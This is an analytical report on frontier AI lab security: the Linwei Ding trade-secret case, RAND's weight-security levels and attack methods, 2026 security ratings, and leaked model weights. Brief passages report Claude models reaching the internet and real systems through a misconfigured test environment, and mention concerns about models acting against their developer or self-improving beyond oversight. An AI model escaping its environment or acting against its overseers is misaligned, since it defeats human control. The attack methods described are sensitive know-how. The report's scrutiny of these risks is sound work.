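After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the two men planned a supercomputer for training large language models. They met several venture capital firms, but none invested, and one complained that the pitch left out too many technical details. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investment programme, and listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee. Prosecutors said that Ding controlled the email address he gave for this man. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said that he had an intern use his Google ID card while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

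Ding was fairly open about his plans in China. In a November 2023 document, his company, Zhisuan, wrote that it had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Yet prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the stolen files to anyone. The closest thing to a disclosure was a demonstration video he shared with MiraclePlus, which prosecutors said presented Google's technology as his own. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), his lawyers later pointed out that the judge had found he never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started. Zhisuan is now defunct. Ding's failure fits DasSarma's view that stolen technical secrets are of little use without a first-rate team.

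### Why the espionage convictions did not stand

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, against 10 for theft, and requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

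In 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the espionage charges against Ding did not require a foreign government to have ordered the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). He called the idea that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, and not just himself, "dubious", but let the charges go to trial. On 29 January 2026, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts.

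The difficulty was that Ding made the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from later in 2023. That autumn he discussed investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state bodies among his prospective customers, and applied to a government programme for attracting talent. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with the state from the beginning, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

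On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding merely intended to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He had upheld the theft verdict in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

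The ruling also matters for claim 3. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government". If that finding had held, the case would have been the clearest example of a state's interest in AI secrets. It is now an example of an employee who wanted to get rich in China. The State Department has still sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, but a sanction requires much less proof than a conviction.

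### Why the sentence was short

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports that the fine was $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that it was $2,500.

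The law allowed up to ten years for each of the seven theft counts, but American judges start from a much narrower guideline range, which in theft cases depends heavily on the money lost. Ding's range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. His lawyers argued for that range, saying that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he intended one. They asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria refused because he thought the range too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", and he imposed a sentence about twice the top of the range.

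Other engineers have received sentences of similar length. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for stealing a Google trade secret that he meant to use for himself and Uber, according to the Justice Department. He and prosecutors had agreed on a loss of up to $1.5 million. Peter Kim got eight months for taking secrets from the chip company Broadcom, which he consulted while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Sentences this short would not deter someone with a valuable offer from a rival.

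### Cases that courts have not decided

A newer case at OpenAI comes closer to what the warnings described. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI after the company found a hidden recording device in a conference room. Executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

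Prosecutors say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also say he planned to fly to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). A court has ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

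If proven, these allegations would show that an insider secretly gathered a frontier lab's plans while in touch with people close to a foreign government, which would be stronger evidence for claim 3 than the 2024 phishing emails. They are still accusations. Prosecutors raised his resources and his ties to Saudi Arabia when arguing for his detention, which depends largely on whether a defendant might flee. Those ties do not prove that any official asked for the recordings. Ding's case is a reason for caution, because the jury was convinced that he had meant to help a state, but the judge found that the evidence could not support that conclusion.

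The charges against three engineers in San Jose, California, are less relevant because the secrets may have had nothing to do with AI. Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, had been arrested by 19 February 2026, according to Breached.company's *FBI Arrests Three Silicon Valley Engineers for Stealing Google Trade Secrets*. A grand jury had indicted them for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, for theft and for obstruction of justice. They moved confidential data to places including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

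In July 2026, Apple sued a frontier lab, OpenAI, for allegedly stealing trade secrets. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), written for Fortune, collects the claims. They are only one company's account of another until a court rules on them, and a company can have commercial reasons to sue a competitor that is hiring its staff. But the suit suggests that secrets may also leak between American companies that recruit from one another, a risk the warnings mostly ignored.

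| Person | Employer | What was taken | Alleged beneficiary | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google | Secrets about AI chips, networking and supercomputer software | Himself and his Chinese start-up; the court rejected the Chinese government | Convicted of theft on seven counts; acquitted of espionage on seven; appealing |
| An engineer, a Saudi national | OpenAI | Allegedly, recordings of executive meetings, uploaded files and photographs of documents | Prosecutors allege ties to the Saudi government | Charged and in custody; no verdict |
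| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi | Silicon Valley technology companies | Allegedly, trade secrets of Google and others | Some data allegedly went to Iran | Charged; no verdict |
| People whom Apple accuses in its suit | Apple | Allegedly, Apple's trade secrets | OpenAI | Civil claim; no criminal charge in this suit |

The only convictions in the table concern technical secrets. No court has convicted an insider of taking a frontier model's weights.

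### Are there Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, thinks the courts have seen very little of the problem. He told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that Chinese spies were already inside both companies and, when pressed, said he was "90% sure". According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he warned that they could take a model at any time and said the labs hire quickly from all over the world with little vetting.

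Coxon has seen the hiring and internal controls at both companies, so he is a good witness to how easily a spy could get in, but a much weaker one to whether any did. He was a researcher, not an investigator, and he gave no name, incident or document. Poor vetting would have given a spy an opportunity, and China has an obvious motive, but we can't infer from either how many people have spied.

A probability of 90 per cent is also less dramatic than it sounds. If two labs together employ 5,000 people, and each person has a one in 2,200 chance of secretly working for Beijing, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them is a spy. Nobody outside the intelligence services has good evidence for the true rate, and if it were ten times lower, the probability would fall to about 20 per cent. The guess would be correct whether the spy was an accountant who reports office gossip or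 an engineer with access to the weights, but only the engineer could do what Coxon fears.

His claim is plausible, but it adds little to the evidence. It would be hard to refute, because outsiders can't tell whether a lab has no spies or only spies nobody has caught.

### Why prosecutions undercount insider theft

A theft reaches a court only if the employer notices it, reports it, and can supply enough evidence for a prosecutor to win. Google closed its first inquiry after accepting Ding's word, and might never have reopened it if he had not promoted himself in a public presentation in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that he had seen similar conduct in other cases, "but not quite as blatantly". A careful thief would have avoided presenting in public, and one who memorised a training method would have left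 no uploads to find.

Employers also have reasons not to report theft by their staff. A trial draws attention to weak security and may expose more of the secrets, while a quiet dismissal does the company little harm. OpenAI did not report its 2023 break-in to the FBI, and a company may be even more reluctant when the thief is an employee.

Prosecutors then have to prove their case, which is especially hard when a foreign state is involved. The Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, in July 2026 after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reports that a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, after a trial without a jury. Some defendants in such cases are innocent, so a failed prosecution should not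 automatically be counted as another hidden theft. But much of what the labs fear is not a crime. An engineer who changes jobs may lawfully take general skills and experience, as Ding more or less told Yuan, and a rival can often get what it needs by offering a higher salary.

### Why nationality is poor evidence

Coxon's remedies include background checks and possibly limits on hiring foreigners, like those for defence contractors. Background checks might help, but the record gives little reason to suspect people by nationality. Ding had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2021. American defence export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a lab following those rules could have let him work on the chips by the time he began copying.

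The list of known cases is also a poor guide to who steals. Investigators find more thefts where they look harder, so the number of Chinese defendants partly reflects the government's priorities. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. In one case from those years, a judge acquitted the researcher Anming Hu after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft verdict.

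Even if Coxon is right, very few of the people singled out by nationality would be spies. Suppose that every spy in the example above belonged to the same group of 500 among the 5,000 staff. Suspicion of any one of those 500 people would still be wrong more than 99 times in 100, and it would drive away researchers the labs need. Ding's conduct offered much better clues. He uploaded files in bulk to a private account and held an undeclared second job, and his badge was used in California while he was in China. A company can check for all of these without asking where anyone was born, and the same checks would apply to an employee like Levandowski, who was leaving for an American rival.

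### Verdict on the insiders in claim 2

The insider half of claim 2 is confirmed for technical secrets. Ding, a mid-level engineer with no known help from a government, took thousands of confidential pages from one of the world's best-resourced technology companies using a note-taking app and a personal account. A jury convicted him and a sceptical judge upheld the theft counts, which makes this the firmest evidence for any of the claims so far. The theft is only weak evidence that the warnings predicted anything, though, because Ding made his first uploads in the same month that Ladish and Heim published their essay.

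It is still unclear whether people were the *weakest* point. Answering that would require comparing thefts by insiders with thefts by outsiders, and both counts leave out undetected thefts. There is also no publicly known case of an insider taking a frontier model's weights. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined that employees would start to copy the files once AGI was visibly close, but Ding's theft, for an unsuccessful start-up, does not test that scenario.

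## How far short of adequate security were the labs, and are they still?

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough for its most capable models, because it might not stop the best government hackers or a sophisticated insider. Four years earlier, its security team had been two part-timers. The most widely used scale for judging a lab's security comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to US national security.

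### How RAND built its scale

RAND published a ten-page interim report in 2023 and the full version in 2024. Sella Nevo, the lead author, and five co-authors limited the full report to the theft of model weights, partly because a lab has a realistic chance of protecting them. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and many of her colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to copy them. A lab could therefore score well on this scale and still lose technical secrets like those Ding took from Google.

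The authors interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security; four independent experts who had worked at such organisations; six national security officials; six prominent figures from the security industry; and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published records, they listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. They included a method if they found that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remained secret.

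The 38 methods fall into nine groups. Attackers can run their own code on a lab's computers, steal or guess passwords, break the access controls, or bypass them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. They can use methods specific to AI, such as distillation, which is training another model on the outputs of the lab's model. They can also listen in on closed networks, enter buildings, tamper with suppliers' products, and bribe or blackmail employees or plant their own.

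*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), describes two attack methods that even some senior security experts don't know about or assume are impossible. The first targets RSA, a common form of encryption that works by repeatedly multiplying and squaring numbers. These two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who can track a computer's power use can break the encryption within minutes. The second uses a $180 USB cable with a small device hidden inside, which lets an attacker control a computer from far away once someone plugs it in. Nevo was sure that if a stranger left one on a technology company's cable shelf, somebody would use it.

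The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary protections. The scores describe a single operation, so they understate what a persistent attacker can do. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of working, ten separate attempts have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The published scores are a rough consensus. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, but much less about states.

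RAND sorts attackers into five numbered classes, from amateurs to the world's strongest intelligence services, and each security level is meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Staff must prove their identity with something besides a password |
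| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | The lab keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | People can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
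| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers |

Each protective measure is required from the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. For example, eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker, so defences against them are needed only from SL4 upwards. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 must also have everything in SL1 and SL2. SL3 also requires two independent layers of protection, in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight.

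SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, and they differ in how high a priority the weights are for the state. The leading states can mount routine operations more than 100 times a year, but they save their greatest effort for a handful of targets. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. He expected the top AI companies to rank much higher, so he thought they needed SL5.

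### What would SL5 require?

RAND reported in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The main obstacle is that companies sell access to their models over the internet, so the weights are in use all day on machines that customers can reach. Nevo and his co-authors thought that existing products could not protect such a system from a determined and capable state. They recommended developing a device, similar to the sealed hardware that banks use for encryption keys, that would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers.

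A lab at SL5 would also have to write its own software or buy it from an extremely reliable source, supervise everyone who came near the weights, and protect the weights as strictly as the US government protects its most secret intelligence. If the service broke down, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. The authors thought labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do all this. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay had made the same point in 2022.

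The large size of the weights helps the defender. If a connection is limited to one megabyte a second, moving a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives someone time to notice. The experts disagreed fiercely about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and have little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would be useless and would badly disrupt it.

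Estimates of how long SL5 would take are loose. The 2024 report's conclusion says only that some of the work may take years. Ladish told his audience that RAND's work suggested the research might take as long as five years, which would mean about 2029, but said he did not know enough to judge whether this was right. He guessed that it would cost about a third of an AI company's or division's total budget, but did not claim that this estimate was well calibrated.

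The experts also disagreed about whether SL5 was the right target. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a top state. If the first group is right, claim 6 exaggerates the effort needed for adequate security. If the second is right, even an extraordinary effort would fail, a possibility Ladish and Heim had left open.

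### Where the labs stood from 2022 to 2026

The 2024 report does not assign security levels to companies, so any lab's rating comes from another source. For 2022, the best evidence is Ladish's recollection of Anthropic's two-person security team. He did not give a level, but Anthropic was almost certainly below SL2, which requires qualified security staff to be available at all times, and two part-timers can't provide that. OpenAI may have been better protected, since its head of security says it began investing in security years before ChatGPT. But in early 2023 a hacker, whom the company believed to be a private individual, got into its staff forum.

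By February 2024, Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people, led by Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and the company planned to double it soon. Ladish's "informed guess" was that most labs were then between SL2 and SL3, meaning they could stop most opportunistic criminals, but not every well-resourced gang, and certainly not a state. He had left Anthropic in 2022 and had spoken to two of RAND's authors, but he cited no audit, and outsiders could not check his guess.

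Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, because Anthropic's levels set precautions according to how dangerous a model could be, while RAND's grade the defences themselves. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to protect its model weights from most attackers, but not the most sophisticated ones. Critics have argued that this exception could cover senior people at the cloud companies whose machines run Claude.

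Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. It classed both sophisticated insiders and states that string together previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards.

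Anthropic's statement about its own security is the strongest evidence on the subject, because the company knows its own systems and had little to gain from admitting that they fall short. Its statement about its rivals is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their defences and its own shortfall looks better if they share it.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, as telling the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered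 far too low to withstand China.

Anthropic responded that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Faisal, of the technology site Paktechstan, adds that the company disputed how the assessments had been described, because RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had told the same newspaper that it treated the protection of its technology "as a matter of national importance", a statement that does not specify its security level.

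If Anthropic is right about the assessments, the ratings are estimates from outside, and RAND could have missed good defences that the company keeps secret or weaknesses that only an insider would see. But Anthropic did not claim a higher level in either account. Its August report also fits the rating fairly well, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, and Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from what its safeguards could handle.

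| Date | Placement | Who made it, and on what evidence | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic had two part-time security staff, which implies a level below SL2 | Ladish, who was one of them; the level is an inference from RAND's requirements | No |
| February 2024 | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Ladish, as an informed guess | No |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's security not good enough against the best state hackers or sophisticated insiders | Anthropic, from knowledge of its own systems | No, but the company was admitting a weakness |
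| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Two unnamed people, citing security reviews, and Rosen | Reuters tried and could not |

### How independent is this evidence?

These sources are less independent of one another, and of the people who gave the warnings, than they first appear. Heim co-wrote the May 2022 essay and Karnofsky wrote some of the other warnings. RAND thanks both for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. The experts it thanks include Clinton (Anthropic's head of security) and Anne Neuberger (a former deputy national security adviser). In December 2026 Neuberger told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more, and should be required to. Ladish had discussed the subject with RAND's authors before he made his estimate. If Anthropic's account is correct, RAND also produced the 2026 ratings.

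More than half of the people RAND interviewed worked or had worked at frontier labs, and eight of them were senior security staff, who would benefit from a report that recommended larger security budgets. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong. The experts who know about defending AI labs are bound to know each other, and RAND also interviewed twelve people from government and the security industry. One of the two peer reviewers worked at another think tank. RAND also says that not all the experts supported all its conclusions. But the scale, the 2024 estimate and the 2026 ratings shouldn't count as three separate confirmations of the warnings.

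Anthropic's admission is better evidence, because Anthropic would have preferred a different answer. The known break-ins also provide some evidence independent of RAND. In May 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP took credentials from OpenAI's internal code repositories, and a lab at SL3 is supposed to withstand criminal groups. But the thieves are not known to have come near the weights, so the theft is consistent with a rating around SL3 but doesn't prove it.

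A security audit would settle more if the auditors had full access to a lab's systems and could publish their verdict without its permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the nearest thing so far, but it examines a different subject, Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, saw only the internal risk report, not the systems it described. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

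Auditors of weight security could not publish everything, because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but they could publish the security level they assigned, how they reached it and how much access they had. A staged theft would be even better. At SL3, RAND requires an elite outside team with access to a lab's designs and code to try to break in, and SL4 adds deliberate attempts to remove the weights. If a lab let such a team publish how far it got, outsiders would for the first time have evidence other than opinions.

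### How a lab can improve and keep the same rating

On paper, the leading labs moved less than one level between February 2024 and December 2026, though they did a good deal to strengthen their defences in that time. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. By November 2026 it had also recruited from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports these details, summarising an earlier Financial Times article. Anthropic had also hired from the intelligence services, for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

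Anthropic took more drastic steps at the end of 2026. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), it moved more than 100 specialists to security work, fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its infrastructure, and began introducing isolated computing clusters. This probably improved security, but the numbers measure effort more than results. Some of the vulnerabilities may have been trivial, and the total also shows how many the infrastructure had contained.

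Such work may not raise a lab's rating, partly because a single gap can hold the rating down. RAND gives the example of a system with excellent security and a less secure copy of the weights somewhere else, which a thief would steal instead. Likewise, better protection against malicious code doesn't make up for poor checks on employees, so a lab may have many of the SL4 measures and still belong at SL3.

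The attackers have also improved. Because RAND defines its security levels by which attackers they stop, a lab has to keep adding protections to stay at the same level. AI models that are good at finding software flaws are an obvious cause of the attackers' improvement, and the labs build these models themselves. A security blogger at ai.rud.is (2026) noticed that offensive hacking has no chapter or formal rating in Anthropic's August report, but accounts for more of the changes than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security.

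The labs are also more attractive targets than they used to be. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials described the danger as neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services would want those discoveries, and the agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. In Ladish's terms, a lab that was once number 400 on a state's list of targets may now be near the top, in which case SL4 would no longer be enough.

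Spies may also be trying to join the labs. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that people had sought jobs with it under false identities, and that it expected more to try. Planting a candidate is one of the 38 methods RAND lists. However, some impostors only want a salary, and the risk section of a filing tends to include everything that might go wrong.

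The rating is also ambiguous because the press accounts don't make clear whether the reviewers checked labs against RAND's 2024 list of SL3 measures, which RAND expected to need correction, or assessed whom the labs could stop today. If they used the list, the rating doesn't account for any advance by attackers since 2024, and a lab rated SL3 may no longer be able to stop the criminals that level is supposed to stop. If they assessed whom the lab could stop today, the same rating means that its defences have kept pace with attackers.

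RAND's classes of attacker also leave out the lab's own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that Claude models had reached the internet and got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by another firm. A lab could protect itself against outsiders with better hacking tools and remain exposed to a model in a badly configured test environment, and that exposure would not change its security level.

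### Why the cost in speed matters

The measures that separate SL3 from the higher levels mostly make it harder for people to work. Rosen said the labs would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to the weights, and that this could slow model development. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

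Some of the experts insisted that no lab could protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unrealistic. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation in favour of cutting. If a lab gives 50 people full access, and its chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of them won't leak the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. A leak is therefore more likely than not.

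The result depends heavily on the 98 per cent figure, which is only illustrative. With 99.9 per cent confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the lab has no other protection. Software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them, which is an SL3 measure, would greatly reduce the risk of giving 50 people access without slowing the lab much.

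Other security measures put a company that adopts them behind competitors that do not. Ladish thought in 2024 that commercial incentives might be enough to get labs to SL3, and some of them perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. Nearly three years later, the two companies that reviewers rated were at or just below SL3. His forecast has held up so far, but he made it after the 2020–2023 warnings and set no deadline.

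The clearest example of security work delaying development is Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next flagship model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company needed the time to finish its security and control systems, according to InfoCity. He was less worried about theft than about AI building better versions of itself faster than people could keep track, so only part of the delay can be attributed to guarding against theft. The company also barred itself from using a newly trained model to speed up its research for 14 days. Amodei asked the US government to require independent security audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models.

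A legal requirement would solve part of the problem that Ladish described, because every American lab would bear the same burden, but it would not bind labs in China. Karnofsky wanted better security to preserve the lead of careful developers, but a lab that gives up too much speed for security loses that lead even if nothing is stolen. How much speed is worth giving up depends on how likely a theft is, and the public evidence on that is poor.

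### Verdicts on claims 1 and 6

Later evidence confirms Claim 1, that frontier labs' defences were far below what was needed to stop a state attacker. Anthropic had only two part-time security staff in 2022, and has admitted that even in 2026 it could not be sure of stopping the best state hackers. The evidence for OpenAI, the 2023 break-in and the December 2026 rating, is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Ladish and Heim's view that criminals would be much easier to keep out than states has also held up well. By late 2026, reviewers placed both companies roughly at the level that stops criminals but not states.

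The claim remains open for Google DeepMind. No public rating covers it, and its parent company has had much longer than the younger labs to learn from attacks by capable hackers. RAND mentions one such attack, Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other American companies well before the warnings. Google may be well ahead of the younger labs at protecting weights, although Ding's case shows that it protected technical secrets poorly.

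Claim 6, that adequate security would take extraordinary effort and would be hard to add late, is partly confirmed. Anthropic's security effort grew from two part-timers to one that could take in over 100 extra specialists at once, but it still had not reached the level the company thought it needed. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example of the disruption that late improvements can cause. Ordinary growth in a security budget has therefore not been enough, and no lab is known to have found a quick or cheap way to stop a state attacker.

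However, Ladish and Heim's "untested hypothesis", that an extraordinary effort could keep a state out, is still untested, because nobody has yet made such an effort. Neuberger's complaint that the labs could do a lot more implies that they have not tried everything. They may have failed to reach SL4 because the task is very hard, or just because they did not want to spend the money or slow down.

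## Have any frontier model weights been stolen?

As of early December 2026, no lab, court or government had publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights. Developers have lost control of weights several times, mostly because someone who had received them legitimately passed them on. The one clear theft was from a small company, whose model was a modified version of a free one. This record covers only cases in which the weights became public, so it would not include a theft by a spy agency that kept its copy secret.

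### The weights that escaped

In March 2022 DasSarma could not think of a stolen model. On 6 October that year, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells software for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. Its source code and image models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks, and the company acknowledged the break-in. Nobody had given the intruder access, so this was a theft rather than a leak. But NovelAI had built its image model by further training Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI had released for anyone to download that August. The thief gained the benefit of that further training, which hobbyists went on to use in their own image generators, but nothing close to the frontier.

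Meta's LLaMA was a much more capable model for its time. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, and in Meta's own tests it performed about as well as the best models Google and DeepMind had described the year before. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, with little effect. But OpenAI released the considerably stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and in July Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor. The leak gave the public a model of that kind about four months early.

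The case closest to the loss of a flagship model came in January 2024, when an anonymous user put a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, the best model Mistral then sold, whose weights the company had not published. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2. Mistral was the best-known AI developer in Europe, but its models were behind GPT-4.

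The largest model to leak was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights. A copy appeared online in July 2024, a day before Meta released the weights publicly. At two bytes per weight the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, but anonymous people still passed it around.

| Model | Date | How it got out | How advanced it was | Theft or leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | An intruder broke into the company's code stores | A modified version of a free model | Theft |
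| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Someone posted a copy that Meta had meant for approved researchers | Near the best published models of 2022, behind GPT-4 | Leak |
| Miqu, from Mistral | January 2024 | A customer's employee passed it on | An older relative of Mistral's best model | Leak |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | An anonymous upload; the source is unclear | Close to the leading models, but due for release the next day | Probably a leak |

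No closed flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is on the list. In 2024, however, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen requests through the ordinary customer interface. In a model of GPT-3's size, that layer would hold only about 0.35 per cent of the weights, and the method does not recover the earlier layers.

In all four cases, the public found out because somebody put the weights online. The table therefore provides little evidence about thefts by people who wanted to keep a model for themselves.

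### What officials and companies have said

The most direct attempt to find out about quieter thefts came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, whose district is in Silicon Valley. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asking for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to illegally access their model weights, and details of their defences. He warned, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model, and that a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity with the same weights.

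Alper added that the public knows of few cases in which malicious actors have stolen model weights, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies. She was right to distinguish distillation from theft of weights, because distillation does not give anyone the weights. She did not name the cases of theft, but NovelAI's is the obvious one.

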